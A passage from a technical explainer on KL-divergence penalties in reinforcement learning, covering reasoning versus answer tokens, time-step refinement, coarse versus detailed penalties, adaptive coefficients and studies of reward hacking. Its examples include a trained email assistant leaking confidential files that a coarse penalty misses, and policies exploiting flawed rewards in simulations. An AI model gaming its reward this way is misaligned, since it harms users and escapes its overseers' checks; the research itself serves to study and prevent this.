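| What the policy changes | Reasoning KL | KL over answers, given the reasoning | Response KL |
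|---|---|---|---|
| only the method: 90% algebra | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| only the answers after each method | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| both, in the optimal proportions | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.136 |

The answer KL is 0.136 nats in all three rows. In the first row, the answer tokens contribute nothing to the response KL, even though the policy gives far more correct answers, so a program that measured KL only on those tokens would miss the change. The policy in the last row multiplies the reference's probability of every correct response by 1.4 and of every incorrect one by 0.4. This gives the lowest response KL possible for its accuracy and makes the gap zero.

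The answer KL is hard to calculate because there are too many possible chains of thought to list. A related problem arises in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which trains a model to raise the total probability of a known correct answer. Samples don't give an unbiased gradient of the log of that probability, so the paper maximises a lower bound. To measure the answer KL when there are only a few possible answers, an engineer can sample many responses and count the answers, as Song and Zhu did with safety tests.

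No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give reasoning and answers separate KL coefficients. In standard practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward arrives at the end of the response and the KL penalty is spread over all its tokens. Several methods do treat some parts of a response differently:

- *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the KL penalty on tokens that are essential to the reasoning. It removes the penalty from redundant tokens once the response exceeds a length limit.
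- *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the KL of the text from the KL of decisions such as whether to stop. A stretch of text contributes one term per token, while a decision contributes a single term.
- *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses tags to mark where the reasoning begins and ends, and discounts rewards only for reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 0.5% to 1.0%, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or shortened its answers too much. The method's KL penalty doesn't use this division.

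Software can easily use the tags to find the boundary needed for separate KL coefficients. However, *KTAE* (2025) notes that training for mathematical reasoning often omits the KL penalty, so there is nothing to divide. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that without the penalty, the reward of a smaller test model crashed as the log-probabilities computed in training and in sampling diverged.

The division between reasoning and answer can matter when a model is trained without answer keys and earns a reward for matching its own most common answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that, in this setting, a KL penalty summed over tokens encourages the model to change its short answer rather than its long reasoning, because each changed token adds to the penalty.

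That argument is based on the number of tokens, but a single token can add more to the KL divergence than a thousand others. If the reasoning ends with "so x = 4", the reference may give the answer "5" a probability of one in a million, and always writing "5" there would add 13.8 nats. Choosing a different method near the start might add less than one nat, since the policy can then continue as the reference would. The table also shows that changing the answers with the least KL divergence can involve both parts. The paper's argument is more convincing when the reasoning leaves the answer open.

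If people or software read the reasoning to check the model's work, two responses with the same answer can have different consequences, and the answer KL alone doesn't account for that difference.

### Shorter time steps

Suppose a robot moves along a line for one second and draws a new velocity at each of n steps. The reference draws from N(0, s²) and the policy from N(b, s²), so the policy is faster by b on average. Each step contributes b² / (2s²), and the total is

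KL = n × b² / (2s²)

With b = 0.1 and s = 0.5 metres per second, each step adds 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 1,000 raises the total from 0.2 to 20 nats, although the policy's average velocity is the same.

This growth reflects a real change in how well the robot's final position distinguishes the two policies. The policy ends 10 centimetres further along on average, whatever the number of steps, but the random part of the velocity averages out, so the standard deviation of the final position is s / √n metres. The KL between the two distributions of final position is therefore b² / (2s² / n). This equals the total over all the steps, so merging the whole trajectory into its end point loses none of the KL.

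The table shows how often an observer who sees only the final position could correctly guess which policy was acting, if both were equally likely beforehand. The last two columns show what happens if the noise is scaled to the length of the step:

| Steps per second | KL with fixed noise | Spread of final position | Correct guesses | Scaled velocity noise | KL with scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
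| 10 | 0.2 | 15.8 cm | 62% | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 cm | 84% | 1.6 m/s | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.6 cm | 99.9% | 5.0 m/s | 0.2 |

With fixed noise, shortening the steps creates two new policies that move more predictably, rather than refining the old behaviour. An engineer can check for this by merging the short steps back into the old ones. If the positions at the old times no longer have the same distribution, the behaviour has changed, and the old KL figure describes different policies.

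In a diffusion process, the variance of the movement in each step is proportional to the step's length, so shorter steps need larger velocity noise, as in the table. The spread of the final position stays at 15.8 centimetres. Each step now contributes b² × (step length) / (2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the position noise added per second. The step lengths add up to one second, so the total doesn't depend on the number of steps.

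If the change in velocity varies over time, the sum approaches an integral as the steps get shorter. Mou (2025), in *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?*, gives the general formula, which in one dimension is

path KL = ½ ∫ average of [ (change in velocity)² / σ² ] dt

Here, recording more time points is a refinement. Suppose the policy is faster than the reference by 0.1 metres per second for half a second, then slower by the same amount for the next half second. Recording only the final position gives a KL of zero. Adding the position at the halfway point raises the KL to 0.2 nats, and further time points don't change it.

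Gao and colleagues show that the path KL of a diffusion policy also approaches an integral of this kind as the number of denoising steps grows. Going from 50 steps to 100 should therefore not double the path KL of the same underlying process, if the noise schedule is adjusted to match.

The limit is finite only if both policies use the same noise. Suppose they have the same average velocity, but the policy's noise has a standard deviation 10% larger. Each step then adds 0.0097 nats, however short it is, so the path KL is 0.097 nats for 10 steps and 9.7 nats for 1,000. The KL between final positions stays at 0.0097 nats. An observer could identify the policy by its extra jitter from the full record, but not from the robot's final position alone. Whether the jitter matters depends on the robot's task, since it may be harmless for a delivery cart but could spill a cup of coffee.

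## Choosing the level of description and resetting the penalty

After changing the description of the actions, an engineer has to decide which differences the penalty should count and how strongly. This takes five steps:

1. Write down the map from each detailed action to its new description, including what happens to outputs that fail or that software replaces.
2. List everything that reacts to the detail: the reward, later decisions, other programs and people. To check the list, swap one version for another in the same situation and see whether anything changes.
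3. Estimate the coarse KL and the within-class KL separately for the current policy.
4. Choose which of the two to penalise, or give each its own coefficient.
5. Reset the coefficient, limit or target, then measure the same policy under the old and new settings.

### What a detailed or coarse penalty covers

The table shows the KL in nats for three changes to the email assistant, each on its own:

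| Change | Every detail counts | Only "send" and "wait" count | "Send with a confidential file" is a third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand wording habits shift from 50/50 to 60/40 | 20.1 | 0 | 0 |
| sending rises from 50% to 80% | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| every sent email carries a confidential file, up from one in 1,000 | 3.45 | 0 | 3.45 |

A detailed penalty covers harms that nobody listed, because limiting the detailed KL also limits the probability of every coarser event. The link Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL and forgetting gives this some support, because nobody had to name the forgotten abilities first.

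However, the penalty for the harmless wording habits is almost six times the penalty for the leak. If the engineer lowers β to 0.01 to allow those habits, the penalty for the leak falls to only 0.035. The assistant sends half the time, so a reward of 0.1 for each attached file would average 0.05 per decision, exceeding that penalty.

A coarse penalty covers only the differences the designer named. Making the leak a separate action adds it to the penalty, but differences nobody thought of are still missed. The choice of description level therefore depends mostly on how complete the list in step 2 is.

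The detailed penalty is the safer default because irrelevant detail adds nothing to it at the optimum. A coarser penalty is easier to justify when wording drift makes up most of the measured KL, persists as training continues, and has passed the swap test.

### Estimating coarse KL when classes are too large to sum

When there are only a few coarse actions, an engineer can estimate the KL divergence by sampling from each policy and counting the actions, as Song and Zhu did. Random errors in the counts push the estimate up. For two identical policies that choose among seven actions, n samples from each give an average estimate of about 6/n nats instead of zero. That is 0.0015 nats for 4,096 samples, but 0.023 nats for the 256 that Song and Zhu drew when their model reasoned before answering. Counting also misses rare harms, since an action that never appears in 4,096 samples could still have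 a probability of about 0.07%.

The models' log-probabilities can help with rare classes, through the identity

reference(c) / policy(c) = average of reference(a) / policy(a) over the policy's actions in class c

When the policy chooses "send", it uses wording A 75% of the time and wording B 25% of the time. The ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's is 0.25/0.60 for A and 0.25/0.20 for B. The weighted average is 0.625, which equals 0.5/0.8, the ratio for "send" as a whole. This equality requires the policy to give some probability to every action in the class that the reference takes. With long texts, a few rare samples dominate the average, so a small sample usually underestimates the reference's probability and overestimates the KL.

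If there are too many coarse actions to count, the engineer can train a classifier on equal numbers of actions from both policies to predict which policy produced each one. An ideal classifier would give "send" a probability of 0.8/1.3, or 61.5%, of coming from the trained policy. The log-odds are 0.470, which equals the log ratio for "send". Averaging the log-odds over the trained policy's actions gives the KL.

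Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used such a classifier to compare the situations that two policies visit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) analyses how many samples the method needs, assuming the classifier can represent the true log ratio. If the classifier can't, the estimate may be too high or too low.

### Separate coefficients for the two parts

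As a compromise, the engineer can penalise both parts at different rates:

expected reward − β_coarse × coarse KL − β_within × within-class KL

For each sampled action, the penalty is β_within times the detailed log ratio plus (β_coarse − β_within) times the coarse log ratio. Setting β_coarse = β_within gives the ordinary detailed penalty, and setting β_within = 0 gives a purely coarse one.

If the detail doesn't affect the reward or later events, every positive β_within leads to the same optimum. If it does affect the reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities within each class by exp(r / β_within) and rescales them. Each class then has the value

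V(c) = β_within × ln average of exp(r / β_within)

where the average is over the reference's choices in that class. The policy picks classes in proportion to reference(c) × exp(V(c) / β_coarse).

Suppose a reward model gives 1.05 for sending with wording A, 1.00 for wording B and 0 for waiting, and the reference uses all four actions equally. The separate coefficients let the assistant change how often it sends without also exaggerating the reward model's slight preference for wording A:

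| β_coarse | β_within | Sends | Wording A among sent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 1 | over 99.9% | 51.2% |

If the problem is instead harmless drift that uses up the penalty, an engineer could make β_within the smaller of the two coefficients. This weakens the protection against any harm still hidden within a class.

Published methods use separate coefficients but usually divide tokens by type, not by class. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rank the tokens in each response by entropy. They apply a weaker KL penalty to the high-entropy tokens, which they associate with reasoning, and a stronger one to the rest, which they associate with factual knowledge. In their experiments, training collapsed without a KL penalty, and a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered final performance.

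*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also targets low-entropy tokens, but its aim is to keep the model exploring. Entropy is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether a token matters. For example, the first token of a refusal may have low entropy even though it is important.

According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, an ordinary penalty hardly constrains decisions because it has far more terms for text, which is a reason to treat decisions separately. But one large decision term can outweigh many small text terms, so an engineer should measure the decision and text parts of the penalty before raising the coefficient on decisions.

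For robots, the two-level bound from Tirumala and colleagues allows separate coefficients for skills and movements. *Compositional Transfer in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that it matters how tightly the choice of skill is constrained. In its experiments, the limit on how far that choice could move during training ranged from one millionth to 1. When the limit was loose, the robot could settle on one skill too early, and only that skill kept learning. When it was tight, the choice barely changed, the skills didn't specialise, and learning was very slow or failed.

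### Resetting a coefficient or limit

A fixed coefficient β on the total KL usually needs no change when an engineer merges actions that differ only in irrelevant detail, because the optimum stays the same. Adjusting β to keep the penalty constant would be a mistake. Suppose β is 0.72, so the best policy sends 80% of the time, and the current policy does too but also prefers wording A. Merging the wordings lowers the current policy's KL from 0.297 to 0.193 nats. Raising β to 1.11 would restore the old penalty, but the best policy would then send only 71% of the time.

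Other settings do need an adjustment:

| Setting | Adjustment after a change of description |
|---|---|
| coefficient on the total KL | none if the detail is irrelevant |
| coefficient on the average KL per token | multiply by the new number of tokens per response and divide by the old number |
| limit, stopping threshold or target | subtract the within-class KL after merging, or add an allowance for harmless drift after refinement |

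The policy can use the allowance in the last row for changes in substance instead of drift. A separate limit on the coarse KL prevents this for differences that the coarse description distinguishes.

The coefficient in the configuration file may also differ from the one for which the trained policy is optimal. The assistant in the first table was trained with β = 0.1, but training hasn't reached the optimum for that value. It sends 80% of the time, which is the optimal rate for β = 0.72.

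Song and Zhu measured such a gap by training in rounds, using each round's final policy as the reference for the next. If every round reached its optimum, m rounds at a penalty coefficient of 0.375 would equal one round at 0.375/m against the original model, or 0.047 after eight rounds. The model's choices matched coefficients about three times as large, which Song and Zhu attribute to limited training. The gap nearly vanished when they set the coefficient to 1.5 or more.

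For two policies that are optimal for different values of the penalty coefficient β, the sum of the KLs in both directions equals the difference in 1/β times the difference in expected reward. An engineer can use this relation to check whether the effective coefficient has changed along with the description. The check needs only coarse action frequencies and rewards.

### How an adaptive coefficient reacts to added drift

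Some training programs adjust β automatically to hold the KL at a target. Lambert gives the rule from the first work to fine-tune language models on human preferences in this way:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Each update can therefore change β by at most 2%. Runs with different random seeds reach about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. Few current recipes adjust β this way, according to Lambert.

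Suppose the controller measures KL over "send" and "wait", with a target of 0.193 nats. The assistant sends 80% of the time and β has settled at 0.72. An engineer then includes the wording in the measurement. The assistant uses wording A for 75% of the emails it sends, and training can't undo this habit. The measured KL jumps to 0.297 nats, 54% above the target, so β starts rising by 2% per update.

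The controller reaches its target again when β is about 0.94 and the assistant sends only 72% of the time. The reward and the task are the same, but the controller has corrected for the wording by reducing useful changes.

With enough drift, the controller can't reach the target. If the thousand wording choices add 20 nats to the KL divergence whether the assistant sends or waits, and training can't remove this drift, β grows tenfold in 117 updates. At that point the best policy sends 53% of the time, and β keeps rising. If the larger β does remove the drift, β falls again, but by at most 2% per update.

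Merging has the opposite effect. If the target was 0.297 nats for all four actions and the engineer merges the wordings without changing the target, the controller lowers β until the assistant sends 86.5% of the time. The controller can avoid both problems by adjusting only β_coarse, using the coarse KL, and keeping β_within fixed.

### Extending a reference to distinctions it never made

Sometimes a new description contains distinctions that the reference lacks. Suppose the assistant could previously only send or wait, and now it can send through the company's server or an outside one. The reference gives "send" a probability of 0.5 but has no probabilities for the two servers, so someone has to supply them.

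Suppose the policy still sends 80% of the time and uses the outside server for 30% of those emails. The coarse KL remains 0.193 nats, and the rest depends on how the engineer extends the reference:

| Outside server's share of sent emails under the reference | KL added, in nats |
|---|---|
| 30%, copied from the policy | 0 |
| 50% | 0.066 |
| 1% | 0.62 |
| never | infinite |

Copying the policy's own choices adds no KL, and any other choice adds some. The old reference therefore sets a minimum for the new KL but no maximum.

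How the reference is extended also affects what training produces. If the reward doesn't depend on the server, the optimal policy uses the outside server as often as the extended reference does. Copying the current policy's server choices into the reference makes its habit the standard, even if the habit began as a mistake. A uniform extension gives each listed server equal probability, so adding ten outside servers to the list would make outside servers the norm.

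If the reference is a working model whose actions already differed in the new detail, the engineer can measure the missing probabilities by running it again and recording that detail. If only the old records remain, or the reference never had the new options, the engineer has to choose the probabilities. A language model given new options will produce probabilities for them, but these reflect its reaction to an unfamiliar prompt rather than known behaviour.

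A new world model can also separate situations that the old one treated as the same. The simplest way to extend the reference is to give it the same action probabilities in both situations. In the earlier example, the policy turns left 90% of the time when a light is on and 10% when it is off. A reference extended this way turns left half the time whether the light is on or off, so the policy incurs a penalty for 0.368 nats of KL divergence at each decision.

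Tirumala and colleagues deliberately restrict the reference's information in this way. They train the reference along with the policy, and they point out that if both had the same information, the best reference would copy the policy and the penalty would vanish. A reference without information about the task has to cover several tasks at once. The reference with the lowest average KL is a mixture of the policies for those tasks, weighted by each task's probability given what has happened so far.

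However, ignoring the new distinction isn't always cautious. Suppose the reference complied with 90% of requests and couldn't recognise the 1% that were forged. Once the agent can recognise them, a penalty for departing from 90% compliance on both genuine and forged requests discourages it from refusing the forged ones.

A change of world model therefore partly undermines the hope that an agent will remain safe by staying near known behaviour. The limit still holds for events that the old description could express, provided the same reference probabilities apply. For new distinctions, the limit depends on how someone extends the reference, and the old KL figure can't show whether that extension is safe.

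### Measuring distance between meanings

Na and colleagues use a Wasserstein penalty, which is smaller for shifts between similar words. They measure the distance between two words using the reference model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. To save computation, they keep only each word's 512 nearest neighbours and treat all others as infinitely far away. Each training step took 2.5% longer than with KL.

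Researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model with each penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs. GPT-4 chose the Wasserstein version in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the figure for summaries was only 53.2%. Changing the formula for the distance between words raised the smaller model's figure for summaries from 60.8% to 64.4%, but that increase was within the spread between repetitions.

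These results support the method for improving text, but they don't show that it limits harm, because similar words can have very different consequences. "Accept" and "reject" appear in similar sentences, so a distance learned from text may put them close together. The penalty for reversing a decision would then be small. A small Wasserstein distance also gives no general limit on the probability of a rare event.

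The coefficient still needs tuning, although Na and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked. If an engineer renames the tokens, each pair of tokens must keep the same distance under the new names, or the measured divergence will change.

### Treating actions with the same next state as one

Entropy bonuses tend to favour results that many actions can produce. To address this, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. In an environment without randomness, this replaces each action's probability in the bonus with the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state.

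Their program finds these classes by learning to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after it. It groups two actions together if either could explain the same change. They report that the method worked in a maze with several identical "right" actions and on standard game and robot benchmarks.

A KL penalty needs this correction less if the reference policy's total probability for each class stays fixed. The same kind of program could still suggest classes for step 2. The program looks only one step ahead, so the engineer must also check for differences in reward and for effects that the recorded state leaves out.

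### Penalising visited states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in the states an agent visits, or in its state-action pairs. They use the occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state or pair, with later steps counting for less.

In a simulation of a diabetes patient, the agent chooses insulin doses, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

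Small differences can add up over many steps, so this is consistent with the data processing inequality, which compares totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the KL between occupancy measures can be up to 100 times the discounted average KL per step, but no more than the discounted total.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the χ²-divergence between occupancy measures. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward under the base policy. If the new policy never visits a state–action pair that the base policy doesn't, then

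true improvement ≥ (1 / r) × [ improvement in training reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

with each improvement measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. For r = 0.8, an improvement of 1 in the training reward guarantees a true improvement of 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

They trained agents on flawed rewards and then measured the true reward. The table gives medians over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher values are better:

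| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL over states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² over states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The advantage over action KL is large for glucose and small for traffic. Each figure uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which an engineer who has only the flawed reward couldn't identify. When a chatbot writes a single response, Laidlaw and colleagues treat it as one action, so penalties on actions and on visits are the same. They expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold longer conversations.

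Later work suggests that the coefficients don't transfer between tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used a coefficient of 0.005 for traffic and 0.06 for glucose, both with KL over visited states and actions. Part of this twelvefold difference may come from different reward scales.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any penalty coefficient could work in four small grid environments. They compared a safe but limited policy, a policy that exploited the reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. A coefficient works only if it ranks the policy trained on the true reward first.

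Suppose the good policy earns 2 more than the safe one at a divergence of 1, while the exploiting policy earns 10 more than the safe one at a divergence of 3. The penalty coefficient must be below 2 for the good policy to beat the safe one and above 4 for it to beat the exploiting one, so no coefficient makes the good policy the best of the three. Using KL and one way of adding randomness to the policies, Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable coefficient in every run of one environment and in no run of the other three. With another way of adding randomness, they found one in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% of runs across the four environments.

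This shows that a penalty on visits can fail to favour the best policy when exploiting the reward yields a very high return. It doesn't rule out a smaller improvement, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three existing policies and didn't train new ones under the penalty.

One proposed method needs no reference policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that experience, and rejects the experience if its current estimate of future reward would fall. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks. It needs initial data without reward exploitation and also depends on how the environment looks to the agent. When experimenters increased the number of supervisors shown in one environment from one to ten, a purely visual change, the method became less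 consistent at detecting exploitation.
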